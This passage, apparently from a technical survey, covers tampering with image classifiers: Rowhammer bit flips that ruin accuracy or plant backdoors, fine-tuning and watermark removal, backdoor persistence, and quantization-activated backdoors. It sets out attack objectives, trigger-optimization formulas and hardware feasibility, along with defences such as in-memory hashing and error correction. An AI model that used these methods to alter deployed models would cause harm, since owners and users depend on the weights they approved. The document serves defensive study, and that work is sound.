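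Two of the four bits lined up with the highest exponent bit of a weight. Flipping either one reduced the networks' accuracy, which had ranged from 56.66% to 80.26%, to between 0.02% and 0.12%. The other two lined up with fraction bits, and flipping either one never reduced accuracy by more than 0.08 percentage points.

These are the most damaging results from 50 attempts per bit and network, each on a different weight. But an attacker wouldn't need many attempts. With one of the two exponent bits, the most damaging of two attempts removed an average of 20% of the original accuracy, and the most damaging of eight removed over 99%. The team could not flip the highest exponent bit of 32-bit weights in the same memory, so it could not do comparable damage to 32-bit networks.

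### Flips that plant a backdoor

A backdoor is harder to plant than random damage because it has to leave most weights working. Early methods had to flip many specific bits. *ROBBIN* (Roy, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that one method needed 84 flips and another needed 12 for ResNet-20, a small 8-bit network.

Li and colleagues reduced the number to one with an attack called OneFlip, which works on 32-bit networks. Like Liu and colleagues' attack on face recognition, it chooses a place in the network first and then designs the trigger to suit it. OneFlip looks for an output-layer weight that one exponent flip can raise to between 1 and 2, so that it exceeds the other weights leaving the same feature. It then adjusts the trigger pattern $\Delta$ and the mask $m$ to excite that feature:

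$$\min_{m,\Delta}\; \sum_x L\big(g((1-m)x + m\Delta),\, e_j\big) + \lambda \lVert m \rVert_1$$

Here $g$ gives the network's features, and $e_j$ is a target in which only the chosen feature $j$ is active. The last term keeps the trigger small or faint, and a larger $\lambda$ favours concealment over effectiveness.

| Data set and network | Original accuracy | Accuracy lost (percentage points) | Attack success |
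|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 87.45% | 0.01 | 99.96% |
| German traffic signs, VGG-16 | 90.85% | 0.16 | 99.35% |
| CIFAR-100, PreAct-ResNet-18 | 74.96% | 0.05 | 99.93% |
| ImageNet, vision transformer | 81.07% | 0.003 | 99.33% |

Li and colleagues report an average success rate of 99.6% and an average accuracy loss of 0.06 percentage points for carefully selected flips. The attack keeps a weight only if the flip lowers accuracy by no more than 0.1% on the attacker's 1,024 clean images, and keeps a trigger only if it works on all of those images.

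*Backdoor Attacks on Neural Networks via One-Bit Flip* introduces SOLEFLIP, which inserts a backdoor into a quantized network by flipping only one bit. A single flip can change a quantized weight substantially. If the top bit of the 8-bit integer –40 changes from 1 to 0, the integer becomes 88, and with a quantization step of 0.01 the weight rises from –0.40 to 0.88. In experiments on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and SVHN (a set of house-number photographs), SOLEFLIP had an average success rate of 98.9% and an average accuracy loss of 0.0%.

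### The flips that real chips produce

An attacker can't flip just any bit, because only some cells in a memory chip are weak enough. On a server that Abumandour and colleagues tested, about 37.4 of every million bits could flip. Suppose that these bits are evenly spread and that an attacker has a gigabyte of this memory, divided into $m = 262{,}144$ pages of 4 kilobytes. With $p = 0.0000374$, the number of pages with a weak cell at one particular position is about

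$$mp \approx 10$$

In about half of those pages the bit flips in the wrong direction, which leaves about five. The expected number of pages with weak cells at two particular positions is $mp^2$, or about 0.0004. An attack is therefore plausible if it needs one exact bit, but nearly hopeless if it needs two on the same page.

A second problem is that a page with the right weak cell will often have others. By the same figures, a page's 32,768 bits include an average of 1.2 weak cells. In a page of 32-bit weights, one bit in 32 is a weight's highest exponent bit, and an unwanted flip there can ruin the classifier.

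Roy and colleagues found that the share of pages containing flippable bits ranged from 7.1% to 60.9% across three memory modules from different manufacturers. When they ran OneFlip on this hardware, unwanted bit flips reduced both accuracy and attack success.

| Network (original accuracy) | Memory module | Clean accuracy after OneFlip | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 (90.21%) | Micron | 77.7% | 83.2% |
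| ResNet-20 (90.21%) | Samsung | 64.2% | 66.7% |
| VGG-16 (93.34%) | SK Hynix | 75.2% | 77.3% |
| VGG-16 (93.34%) | Micron | 52.5% | 85.6% |
| VGG-16 (93.34%) | Samsung | 66.7% | 70.1% |

On the SK Hynix module, which had the fewest weak cells, OneFlip still worked well with ResNet-20. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to OneFlip, because Roy and colleagues gave every attack a trigger of the same size in the same place, whereas OneFlip normally adjusts the trigger's shape to the chosen feature. They also hammered each page long enough to produce all its reproducible flips.

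Their own attack, ROBBIN, uses the extra flips. It starts from a record of the bits that flip in a particular module. For each page of weights, it estimates which of the available flips would help the backdoor. It then tests the most promising combinations with all their side effects and keeps those that raise attack success without reducing clean accuracy too far. ROBBIN's success rate was about 90% or more on all three modules with both networks, and clean accuracy generally stayed around 85% or higher. It needed far more than one flip, with the 8-bit networks taking between 70 and 434.

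Much of ROBBIN's success comes from its trigger, a 10-by-10-pixel patch that covers about a tenth of a CIFAR-10 image. When the team kept ResNet-20's weights off the vulnerable pages of the Micron module, the patch still sent 62% of images to the target class in the 8-bit network and 49% in the 32-bit one. With the flips, those rates rose to 95% and 90%. The altered weights therefore added 33 and 41 percentage points, and the rest came from the patch acting as an ordinary adversarial example. A success rate reported without this baseline overstates the damage to the model.

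*BridgeHammer* (Wang, Roy and Fei, 2026) extended the method to computers whose main processor and GPU share memory, as in many laptops. A program on the main processor caused the flips, and the GPU then computed with the altered weights. All six tests used CIFAR-10.

| Network and format | Original accuracy | Accuracy after the flips | Attack success | Flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, 8-bit | 90.5% | 82.8% | 89.7% | 70 |
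| VGG-16, 8-bit | 92.0% | 91.5% | 90.1% | 319 |
| ResNet-50, 8-bit | 90.9% | 87.3% | 84.4% | 1,513 |
| ResNet-20, 32-bit | 91.3% | 85.0% | 90.0% | 359 |
| VGG-16, 32-bit | 93.3% | 85.9% | 90.2% | 496 |
| ResNet-50, 32-bit | 96.1% | 85.1% | 88.7% | 1,701 |

The average success rate is 88.9%, and clean accuracy averages 86.3%, about 6 points below that of the original networks. An owner who measured accuracy on the running system would probably notice the 11-point loss on the 32-bit ResNet-50, but not the half-point loss on the 8-bit VGG-16. The attack also requires the attacker to pause the victim's program, which an ordinary user can't normally do to another user's program.

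### Attacks without knowledge of the weights

OneFlip and ROBBIN require the exact weights. An attacker can download these if the victim uses a public model unchanged, but not if the victim has privately trained it further. Abumandour and colleagues' CoarseHammer attack needs only the network's architecture, meaning the arrangement and sizes of its layers.

CoarseHammer exploits the fact that an 8-bit network usually stores its biases at higher precision, often as 32-bit integers, because they take up little space and rounding them would shift every output. Flipping bit $k$ of such a bias shifts it by $2^k$ steps, whatever its value. These steps are finer than those of the weights, but a 32-bit integer covers many more of them. With a bias step of 0.0005, for instance, flipping any of the top 21 bits would shift the bias by more than 1, and flipping the top bit would shift it by about a million,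 so the attacker doesn't have to choose a particular bit.

In an 8-bit ResNet18, flipping one random bit among the high-precision numbers reduced accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points. The median drop from flipping a bit among the 8-bit weights was zero. Those weights make up at least 90% of the stored bits in the six tested networks of this kind, so quantization protects well against random faults but not against an attacker who targets the biases.

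This tolerance also makes the attack feasible on memory with very few weak cells. Take a gigabyte in which only one bit in 100 million can flip. The chance that some page offers one exact bit is about 0.26%. If any of 1,200 bits on the page will do, the chance is

$$1 - (1 - 10^{-8})^{262{,}144 \times 1{,}200} \approx 96\%$$

Abumandour and colleagues carried out the attack on a real server with two Samsung memory modules. Median accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.9% to 10.1% for ResNet18 and from 96.1% to 13.4% for ResNet50. Always naming the most common class in the test sample would have scored 11.2%. For a network that detects whether a picture contains a person, accuracy fell from 85.4% to 50.2%, about what random guessing would score. Fewer than 3% of runs crashed the victim's program.

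CoarseHammer only destroys accuracy. To plant a backdoor, an attacker would need to know which weights respond to which features, so keeping the weights secret still gives some protection.

### Which machines are exposed

In all these experiments, the attacker can run a program on the machine that holds the classifier's weights. Most attackers can't do this when only the owner uses the machine, but cloud customers may share a machine. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues note that dividing a GPU's memory channels between customers, or giving each customer a whole GPU, would prevent one customer from using their attack on another's model.

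The type of chip also matters. The same team found no flips on an RTX 3080 or on an A100, which has a different kind of memory. GPU attacks produced only a few flips on the A6000 in 2025, but the number grew quickly in 2026. According to Schneier on Security's *Rowhammer Attack Against NVIDIA Chips*, the GeForge attack, made public that April, produced 1,171 flips on an RTX 3060. In September, *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) compared the flip rates of all the attacks so far.

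| Attack | GPU | Flips per gigabyte |
|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer (2025) | A6000 | 16 |
| GeForge (April 2026) | A6000 | 18 |
| GPUBreach (April 2026) | A6000 | 45 |
| GDDRHammer (April 2026) | A6000 | 758 |
| GPUThor (September 2026) | A4000 | 72,768 |
| GPUThor (September 2026) | A4500 | 75,024 |
| GPUThor (September 2026) | A6000 | 114,488 |
| GPUThor (September 2026) | A5000 | 377,552 |

The A5000's rate is roughly 45 flips per million bits, similar to that of the server in the CoarseHammer tests. GPUThor caused no flips on the newer GPUs the team tried, or on those with other types of memory. The experiments did not target classifiers, so the table does not show how much accuracy a network would lose from these flips.

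#### Error-correcting memory

Error-correcting memory stores extra bits with the data and uses them to find and repair faults. On the GPUs in the GPUThor study, it can repair one wrong bit and detect two in each 16-byte block, which holds four 32-bit weights. It would therefore have repaired every flip that GPUHammer found. It would also repair OneFlip's single flip, unless other bits flipped in the same block.

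Three wrong bits in one block can defeat this code, because it treats them as a single error and flips a fourth bit that was correct. Lin and colleagues searched four sections of an A6000's memory with error correction switched on. They caused 94 errors that the code detected but could not repair, and only one silent corruption. A detected error of this kind stops the GPU until someone resets it, so an attack on a classifier would usually cause an outage instead of a wrong answer. The four wrong bits left by a silent corruption are all in one small block, which would also have to contain weights useful to the attacker.

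Error correction slows the A6000 by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of its memory. *GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan et al., 2026) found two cloud providers that left it off by default on such GPUs. The paper's attack flips bits to take control of the tables that determine which parts of the GPU's memory each program may use. The attacker can then write to any of that memory, including a classifier's weights, without having to find a weak memory cell that holds the right bit. GPUThor achieved similar control on the A6000 with error correction switched on. Error correction therefore stops the simple attacks on weights but isn't a complete defence.

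Roy and colleagues propose keeping weights off vulnerable memory pages. On the Micron module, this restored ResNet-20's accuracy to 91%, and the trigger had no more effect than on an unaltered network. The method requires a complete record of the weak cells. Excluding every vulnerable page would also have made 7.1% of one module's memory unavailable for weights, and 60.9% of another's.

### Why a check at loading misses the change

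A typical integrity check calculates a hash, a short fingerprint of the weight file, and compares it with the publisher's value before the program loads the file. If a bit later flips in memory, the file would still pass the check, because these attacks never write the altered weights back to disk.

An investigation can miss the change in the same way. Roy and colleagues point out that an auditor who reloads the model from disk will examine clean weights, and restarting the service removes the altered ones. An owner who suspects a flip should therefore save a copy of the weights in memory before restarting. Li and colleagues note, however, that a flip in the final stage of training can become part of the saved model, and a hash that the publisher calculates afterwards would match the backdoored file.

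A check can catch a flip in a deployed classifier only if it reads the weights that the classifier is using. Wang and colleagues built such a check for their shared-memory system. The check computes a SHA-256 hash, a standard cryptographic fingerprint, of the weights in memory just before the classifier runs, and blocks the classifier if the hash differs from a reference value.

| Network, 8-bit | Size of the weights | Median time for the check |
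|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 262 KiB | 2.42 ms |
| VGG-16 | 14.3 MiB | 111 ms |
| ResNet-50 | 24.3 MiB | 206 ms |

At this speed, checking a 32-bit ResNet18 with 11 million weights would take about a third of a second. That is acceptable at start-up but slow if the system repeats the check for every image. Wang and colleagues run the check once per deployment, so it would miss a later flip. Repeating it every ten minutes would detect a lasting change within about ten minutes.

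The check must also hash the copy of the weights that the network is using. A GPU with its own memory holds a separate copy, so hashing the one in the computer's main memory would miss a flip on the GPU. The hash must include the biases too, since CoarseHammer can ruin a quantized network without changing any of its 8-bit weights.

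## Fine-tuning a released model

Fine-tuning changes almost every weight, usually by very little, whereas a bit flip changes one weight, sometimes by a huge amount. Anyone with a copy of the model and some labelled images can fine-tune it. Most people who do so want to improve the model or fit it to a new task, but the result is still a different model from the one its owner approved. Abuadbba and colleagues count fine-tuning among the attacks that *DeepiSign* should catch.

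### How far the weights move

Fine-tuning repeats the step that trained the network in the first place:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta)$$

The gradient $\nabla L$ contains a slope for each weight, which is how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased. Each step moves the weight in the opposite direction by the slope times the learning rate $\eta$. With a slope of 2, a weight of 0.5 becomes 0.4998 at a learning rate of 0.0001 and 0.498 at a rate of 0.001. If the slope stayed the same for 1,000 steps, the weight would end at 0.3 at the lower rate and $-1.5$ at the higher one. Real slopes shrink or change sign as the loss falls, so most weights move much less.

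The slopes depend on the data. In the output layer, the slope for a weight is the value of its feature times $p_k - y_k$, the predicted probability minus the label, as in the corner-pixel example. An image that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore barely changes these weights, but the same image with a false label changes them much more.

The number of steps is the number of passes through the data times the number of batches in each pass. Ten passes through the 60,000 MNIST digits in batches of 100, for example, make 6,000 steps. For plain gradient steps, the total distance that the weights travel has a simple limit:

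$$\lVert \theta_T - \theta_0 \rVert \;\le\; \eta \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \lVert \nabla L(\theta_t) \rVert$$

A short fine-tuning run at a low learning rate keeps the weights close to those of the released model, but even one step normally changes them.

### Four standard regimes

Whoever fine-tunes the model also decides which layers can change and whether to keep the released output layer. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use four combinations of these choices in *DeepTracer*, a paper on tracing stolen models.

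| Regime | Output layer at the start | Layers that training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune last layer (FTLL) | As released | Output layer only |
| Fine-tune all layers (FTAL) | As released | All |
| Re-train last layer (RTLL) | New random weights | Output layer only |
| Re-train all layers (RTAL) | New random weights | All |

In a ResNet18 for 43 traffic signs, the output layer holds 22,059 weights and biases, about 0.2% of the network. The two last-layer regimes change only how the network weighs an image's features, while the other two can also change what the features respond to.

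A new output layer starts with a high loss. With 100 classes, it gives each one a probability of about 1%, so the loss is about $-\ln 0.01 = 4.6$, while a well-trained layer has a loss near zero on images like those it was trained on. If all layers are trainable, some of this initial error also propagates to the earlier layers and changes their weights more than ordinary fine-tuning would.

Users often choose something in between. In the transfer to Swedish signs, Gu and colleagues trained the last three layers from random weights.

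### When the altered model is more accurate

In *DeepiSign*, Abuadbba and colleagues tested fine-tuning by changing only the learning rate, from 0.0001 to 0.001. They used no trigger or false labels. They report a slight increase in accuracy but give no figures. They describe fine-tuning as a slight manipulation by an adversary, which may lower or even improve accuracy. They say that changing more settings could have made the attack easy to detect.

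Fine-tuning the model in this way has no obvious benefit for an attacker. An honest engineer might do the same to improve the classifier, and the finished weights contain no record of intent. The new learning rate does not distinguish an attack from honest training either, because more training at the old rate would also have changed the weights. The test is therefore a weak simulation of malicious tampering, but it does show whether a checker reacts to ordinary further training.

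An owner has good reason to want an integrity scheme to report that fine-tuning has changed a model. Approval rests on tests of one particular set of weights, perhaps including accuracy on each class and behaviour in fog or at night, and those results don't automatically apply to the fine-tuned weights $\theta'$. Average accuracy may have risen while accuracy on one important class fell. Someone who retrained the model without permission may also have added a backdoor that no clean test image would reveal. If the scheme reports a difference, the owner can test the new model and, if it is better, approve it as a new version.

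The test is also fairly easy for a checker that reads the weights, because full retraining changes nearly all of them. Retraining only the output layer for a few steps would be a harder test.

### Adapting a model, corrupting it and removing its watermark

The same update can serve very different purposes, one of which is adapting a model to a new task. Yang and colleagues took a small network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images, and fine-tuned it to read MNIST digits. When they trained only the output layer, the network classified about 70% of digits correctly. When they trained all layers, it classified about 87% correctly. Features learned from clothing evidently help somewhat with digits, but better results require new features.

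Corrupting a model needs only different data, such as the malicious samples that taught He and colleagues' network to misread stop signs.

A thief may also fine-tune a stolen model to remove the owner's watermark, which is often a backdoor that makes the model give unusual answers to certain images. *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* (Adi, Baum and colleagues, 2018) used such a watermark, and Yang and colleagues cite it when discussing fine-tuning as a removal attack.

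Each special image in *DeepTracer* combines four shrunken pictures from four different classes. The marked network assigns these images to a class that an unmarked network would be very unlikely to choose. This happened for 100% of the selected images on marked models and 0% on unmarked ones. The owner claims a match if the rate exceeds 20%.

Yang and colleagues tried to remove the mark by fine-tuning on the original task. Updating all layers weakened the mark more than updating only the last one, and re-training weakened it more than fine-tuning. In the hardest case, re-training all layers on CIFAR-100, the rate fell to 56.70%, still far above the threshold. The mark also remained when the task changed from classifying clothes to classifying digits.

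| Regime | Accuracy on digits | Watermark success |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune last layer | 69.86% | 86.75% |
| Fine-tune all layers | 86.56% | 79.75% |
| Re-train last layer | 69.93% | 86.20% |
| Re-train all layers | 86.71% | 84.00% |

These results are less reassuring for owners than they look. Gu and colleagues' ordinary network classified 99.5% of MNIST digits correctly, so the adaptation stopped well short of what the task allows, and a more thorough thief might have damaged the watermark more. The figures for the two re-training regimes are also hard to explain unless the testers put the old output layer back for the check, because a new output layer can't learn from digits which class the owner had chosen. In another of the transfers, from CIFAR-100 to 100 ImageNet classes, the watermark worked on an average of 74.48% of its images, but accuracy on the new task averaged only 8.72%,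 so few thieves would want the model.

A single watermark can't both prove ownership and check integrity. An owner who wants to prove theft needs a mark that survives fine-tuning, so 56.70% is a success. An integrity check needs a fragile watermark that the same training breaks, because otherwise the altered model would still appear to be the approved one.

### A backdoor after transfer to Swedish signs

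A user who fine-tunes a downloaded model may unknowingly start from a backdoored one. Gu and colleagues compared two Swedish traffic-sign networks, one built from a clean U.S. network and the other from a backdoored one. Both used clean Swedish training images.

| Starting network | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 72.7% | 70.2% | 2.5 |
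| Backdoored | 74.9% | 61.6% | 13.3 |
| Backdoored, with its trigger signal amplified 20 times | 68.3% | 45.1% | 23.2 |

A user comparing the first two networks on clean signs would have chosen the backdoored one. When part of a sign was covered, the honest network lost 2.5 percentage points on average but 17.3 points on warning signs. The backdoored network lost 22.6 points on warning signs, so most of that loss may have little to do with the backdoor. On mandatory signs, by contrast, the honest network lost 4.8 points and the backdoored one lost 22.3.

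The abstract of *BadNets* reports a 25% drop in accuracy, which matches the result for the amplified version, whose accuracy on triggered signs is 25.1 points below the honest network's. Without amplification, the gap is 8.6 points, a much weaker effect than in the U.S. network.

The neurons that responded to the trigger in the U.S. network still did so in the Swedish one, since the convolutional layers had not changed. The new layers, however, were trained only on clean signs. Clean signs barely activate the trigger neurons, so the gradients for the weights leading out of them are nearly zero, and the weights probably stay close to their random starting values. When the trigger appears, the neurons send a strong signal through these weights and disturb the class scores. This would explain why the trigger lowered accuracy in all five Swedish classes, and why a stronger signal lowered it further.

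### Why networks forget

Neural networks tend to lose old abilities when they train on something new, an effect called catastrophic forgetting. The update lowers the loss on the new images, $L_{\text{new}}$, and nothing in it protects the old behaviour. For a small step, the loss on some older task changes by approximately

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}} \approx -\eta\,\nabla L_{\text{old}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{new}}$$

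The network also improves on the old task if the two gradients point in similar directions, which makes their dot product positive, and gets worse on it if they point in opposing directions. For example, if two weights have slopes of 2 and 0 on the new task and –1 and 3 on the old one, the dot product is –2, so a step with a learning rate of 0.01 raises the old loss by about 0.02. If the old slopes were 0 and 3 instead, the dot product would be zero and the step would leave the old loss unchanged.

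Fine-tuning on clean images can make a network forget behaviour it learned earlier, which may include a backdoor. But a backdoor that is completely inactive on clean images gets no gradient from them, so training on them can't remove it directly. In practice, few features are completely inactive, and changes elsewhere in the network can disrupt the path from the trigger to the wrong answer.

### When clean fine-tuning removes a backdoor

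In *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, Song, Song and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all layers of backdoored networks on a set of clean images 5% the size of the original training set. They tried three kinds of trigger: a small white square (BadNet), a slight warping of the whole image (WaNet), and a pattern that differs from image to image (Input-Aware).

| Backdoor | Data set | Attack success before | Attack success after | Runs that reached 10% or less |
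|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNet | CIFAR-10 | 94.51% | 3.00% | 3 of 3 |
| BadNet | CIFAR-100 | 88.93% | 1.81% | 3 of 3 |
| BadNet | German traffic signs | 94.81% | 1.92% | 3 of 3 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-10 | 99.53% | 9.83% | 2 of 3 |
| WaNet | CIFAR-100 | 99.40% | 8.99% | 3 of 3 |
| WaNet | German traffic signs | 99.71% | 2.96% | 1 of 3 |
| Input-Aware | All three | 86.25–95.06% | – | 0 of 9 |

The "after" column makes fine-tuning look more effective than it is. The team saved each network at nine points during training and kept the most accurate version with an attack success rate of at most 10%. The averages exclude runs that produced no such version, including two of the three WaNet runs on traffic signs. A user couldn't select versions this way, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. The results also depend on the architecture. Fine-tuning failed against Input-Aware on the main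 networks but brought its success rate within the 10% limit on a VGG19 trained on CIFAR-100.

The fine-tuning used a high initial learning rate of 0.01, the same as in the original training of the BadNet and WaNet networks and ten times the raised rate in the *DeepiSign* test. Weight decay, which pulls every weight slightly towards zero, can't account for the backdoors' removal, because with these settings it would shrink a weight by only about 2.5% over the full 1,000 steps on CIFAR-10. The backdoors must have disappeared mainly because training on clean images disturbed the features they relied on.

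Freezing layers during fine-tuning can preserve a backdoor. *Poison-then-Hide* (Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues, 2026) cites an older attack designed for users who freeze part of the network. The attack's success rate fell from 99% to 0% when users fine-tuned every layer.

However, training the layers that contain the backdoor doesn't always remove it. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) reports results for an attack that alters only fully connected layers. A defender fine-tuned exactly those layers on a few hundred clean images for 20 epochs, also at a learning rate of 0.01. The table gives attack success before and after fine-tuning.

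| Network | CIFAR-10 | House numbers (SVHN) | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional network | Above 99% throughout | 75.5% to 71.1% | 75.0% to 4.9% |
| Vision transformer | Above 99% throughout | 95.5% to 63.6% | 70.8% to 56.2% |
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% to 40.3% | Down to 3.1% | 60.8% to 21.9% |

Clean accuracy was not a reliable sign of whether fine-tuning had removed the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, a single epoch raised the small network's accuracy from 74.1% to 79.1%, close to the 80.2% of an unaltered network, but the backdoor worked as well as before. A user could easily have concluded from the recovered accuracy that the backdoor was gone.

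#### The choice of images

A defender who no longer has the original training data must fine-tune on other images, and the choice of images affects both clean accuracy and how well the backdoor is removed. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025, *Revisiting the Auxiliary Data in Backdoor Purification*) fine-tuned a CIFAR-10 network with a BadNets backdoor on several small sets of clean images. With images held back from the original set, clean accuracy was 88.72% and attack success was 1.90%. ImageNet images shrunk to the same size gave a similarly low attack success of 1.67%, but clean accuracy was only 76.42%. Computer-generated images gave 86.19% clean accuracy and 3.23% attack success.

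Fine-tuning on the ImageNet pictures therefore lowered the network's accuracy by 12.3 percentage points without removing meaningfully more of the backdoor. Images that the network had already seen in training preserved clean accuracy best, but fine-tuning on them did little against a backdoor whose trigger blends a second picture into the whole image. Wei and colleagues suggest that unfamiliar images push the weights further from their backdoored starting point. The slope formula supports this, since a network that already fits its images has almost no error left to learn from.

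These results may not hold for other networks. Abad, Krček and colleagues (*SoK*, 2025) reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on MNIST or CIFAR-10, and only about 20% on ImageNet. They also ran more than 3,000 experiments, in which the effectiveness of defences varied substantially with the data set, the architecture and the attack.

### Backdoors that return

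A low attack success rate after fine-tuning may mean that the backdoor is gone, or only that the trigger no longer changes the model's answer. In the single-weight example, a triggered yield sign changes class if the backdoor adds more than 6 to the target's logit. Fine-tuning that reduces the addition from 7 to 5 makes the attack fail on this sign, although most of the altered weight remains. A little more training that raised the addition above 6 again would restore the attack.

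Song and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found remains of backdoors in repaired networks. Min and colleagues showed that networks with low attack success after a repair could rapidly recover the backdoor, and Zhu and colleagues found that an attacker could reactivate suppressed backdoors. *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) likewise describes leftover backdoor features in supposedly purified models, and concludes that existing repairs give a false sense of security.

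*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) measured how quickly a backdoor came back after different defences in LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about pictures. Further training on as few as 50 poisoned samples restored a high attack success rate after two older defences, but the rate rose much more slowly after the paper's own defence, which removes certain directions from the weights. The comparison also included a model without any defence. Adding a model that had never had a backdoor would be useful, because 50 poisoned samples might also plant a backdoor from scratch.

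Clean fine-tuning can even activate a backdoor. Jin and colleagues report backdoors that were dormant at release and became active after a user fine-tuned every layer on clean images, with attack success rates of up to 97%. Users therefore need to test the fine-tuned model as well as the downloaded one.

### Changed answers at equal accuracy

Two models with the same accuracy may disagree on many images. Let $\hat{y}_\theta(x)$ be the class that a model with weights $\theta$ predicts for image $x$. The share of $N$ test images on which fine-tuning changed the answer is

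$$d = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\hat{y}_{\theta'}(x_i) \neq \hat{y}_{\theta}(x_i)\big]$$

where the bracketed term counts as 1 if the two answers differ and 0 otherwise. Computing $d$ takes the original model but no labels. With labels, the owner can also see which changes were for the worse. Here is an invented example with 1,000 traffic signs.

| True class | Images | Right both times | Newly wrong | Newly right | Wrong both times | Change in class accuracy (points) |
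|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 50 | 38 | 10 | 0 | 2 | –20.0 |
| Speed limit | 450 | 420 | 6 | 12 | 12 | +1.3 |
| Other | 500 | 472 | 4 | 8 | 16 | +0.8 |
| All | 1,000 | 930 | 20 | 20 | 30 | 0.0 |

Both models classify 950 of the 1,000 signs correctly, but 40 answers went from right to wrong or from wrong to right. If the models also gave different wrong answers to 5 of the 30 signs they both got wrong, the disagreement rate $d$ would be 4.5%. Two models that are each 95% accurate can disagree on up to 10% of images, because each is wrong on 5% and at least one must be wrong wherever they differ.

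Per-class accuracy shows the problem with stop signs but hides changes that offset each other within a class. In the "Other" row, 12 images changed, with 8 becoming correct and 4 becoming incorrect, but accuracy reflects only the net gain of 4.

Song and colleagues found the same pattern in their repaired networks. When they fine-tuned the BadNet traffic-sign network on clean images, overall accuracy rose by an average of 0.47 percentage points, but the worst-affected class lost 7.52 points. The worst-affected fifth of the 43 classes lost an average of 1.64 points, or about 14 points in total, so roughly half of that loss fell on a single class. On CIFAR-100, overall accuracy fell by 0.58 points and the worst class lost 13.67, but the worst fifth lost an average of 7.05, so the damage was spread over many more classes.

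The worst class is by definition an extreme, and on traffic signs its loss may come from very few images. In a class with 60 test images, a loss of 7.52 points amounts to four or five images. CIFAR-100 has 100 test images per class, so a loss of 13.67 points amounts to about 14 images, which is harder to attribute to a few borderline cases.

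## Compression and quantization as changes to a model

People compress a model to save memory, time or money, and hope that its behaviour stays the same, whereas they usually fine-tune one to change what it does. Quantization rounds each weight so that it can be stored in fewer bits. Pruning sets some weights, usually the smallest, to zero so that the program can skip them. Both methods leave the model with different weights from the ones its owner approved, and the rounding in quantization can activate or create a backdoor.

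### How rounding changes an answer

Quantization replaces a weight $w$ with the nearest multiple of a step size $s$:

$$Q(w) = s \cdot \text{round}(w/s)$$

A quantized file stores each weight $w$ as the whole number $\text{round}(w/s)$, along with the shared step size $s$. A common rule sets $s$ to the largest absolute weight divided by 7 for 4-bit storage, or by 127 for 8-bit storage.

Suppose that the logit for "Stop" depends on four weights, the largest of which is 0.70. The 4-bit step is then 0.1.

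| Weight | Stored number | Weight after rounding | Feature | Contribution before | Contribution after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.44 | 4 | 0.4 | 5 | 2.20 | 2.00 |
| –0.16 | –2 | –0.2 | 3 | –0.48 | –0.60 |
| 0.23 | 2 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 0.70 | 7 | 0.7 | 4 | 2.80 | 2.80 |
| Logit | | | | 5.44 | 5.00 |

No weight changes by more than 0.04, but the logit for "Stop" falls by 0.44. If the logit for "Speed limit 80" stays at 5.2, the answer changes from "Stop" to "Speed limit 80". With 8 bits, the step is about 0.0055, the logit for "Stop" changes by only 0.01, and the answer stays the same.

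In this example, all the errors happen to lower the logit. Usually they partly cancel, as random changes to weights do. With 512 features of value 1 and a step of 0.1, the logit typically shifts by about $0.1\sqrt{512/12} \approx 0.65$. An attacker who gives all the errors the same sign can shift it by up to $512 \times 0.05 = 25.6$.

A confident answer survives larger changes. Evans and Tanner (2026), in *Theory of Minimal Weight Perturbations in Deep Networks*, prove that a weight change $\Delta\theta$ can alter a correct answer only if

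$$\gamma \le \sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert \Delta\theta \rVert$$

Here $\gamma$ is the margin, the lead of the correct logit over the next one, and $L$ limits how fast the logits can change with the weights. For one image with a margin of 2.55, pruning 10% of a ResNet18's weights gave a right-hand side of 1.61, so the prediction could not change. It did change at 17%, when the right-hand side had reached 72.87. The limit is therefore very cautious. It also applies to one image at a time and relies on an estimate of $L$.

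### Why a host might serve a smaller model

He and colleagues treat compression as an attack because a cloud host can profit from it. The customer pays for the uploaded model, while the host saves storage and computing time by running a smaller one. According to PyTorch's documentation, storing a model in 8-bit rather than 32-bit form makes it four times smaller, and hardware typically runs 8-bit calculations two to four times faster. Even if the host doesn't intend to cause wrong answers, the customer gets a model they haven't tested.

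In *VerIDeep*, He and colleagues converted a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network from 32-bit to 8-bit weights. The model shrank to a quarter of its size, and its accuracy on the 10,000 test images fell from 87.6% to 84.1%.

That is a large loss for 8-bit storage. Hong, Panaitescu and colleagues (2021), in *Qu-ANTI-zation*, converted three ordinary CIFAR-10 networks to 8 bits, and none lost more than 0.1 percentage points. A cruder choice of step size might explain the difference. If a host compressed the model more carefully, the customer would have much less to notice.

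### Models trained to misbehave after rounding

Hong and colleagues mainly studied models that behave normally until a user quantizes them. The attacker trains the model, releases it at full precision and leaves the conversion to the user. To plant a backdoor, the attacker minimizes a loss of the form

$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda\left[\alpha L(f(x_t), y) + \beta L(f_Q(x_t), t)\right]$$

where $f$ is the full-precision model, $f_Q$ is its quantized version, $x_t$ is an image with the trigger and $t$ is the target class. The first term rewards ordinary accuracy. The second trains the full-precision model to ignore the trigger, and the third trains the quantized model to respond to it. The attacker can add up the bracketed terms for several bit widths, because the user's choice may be unknown.

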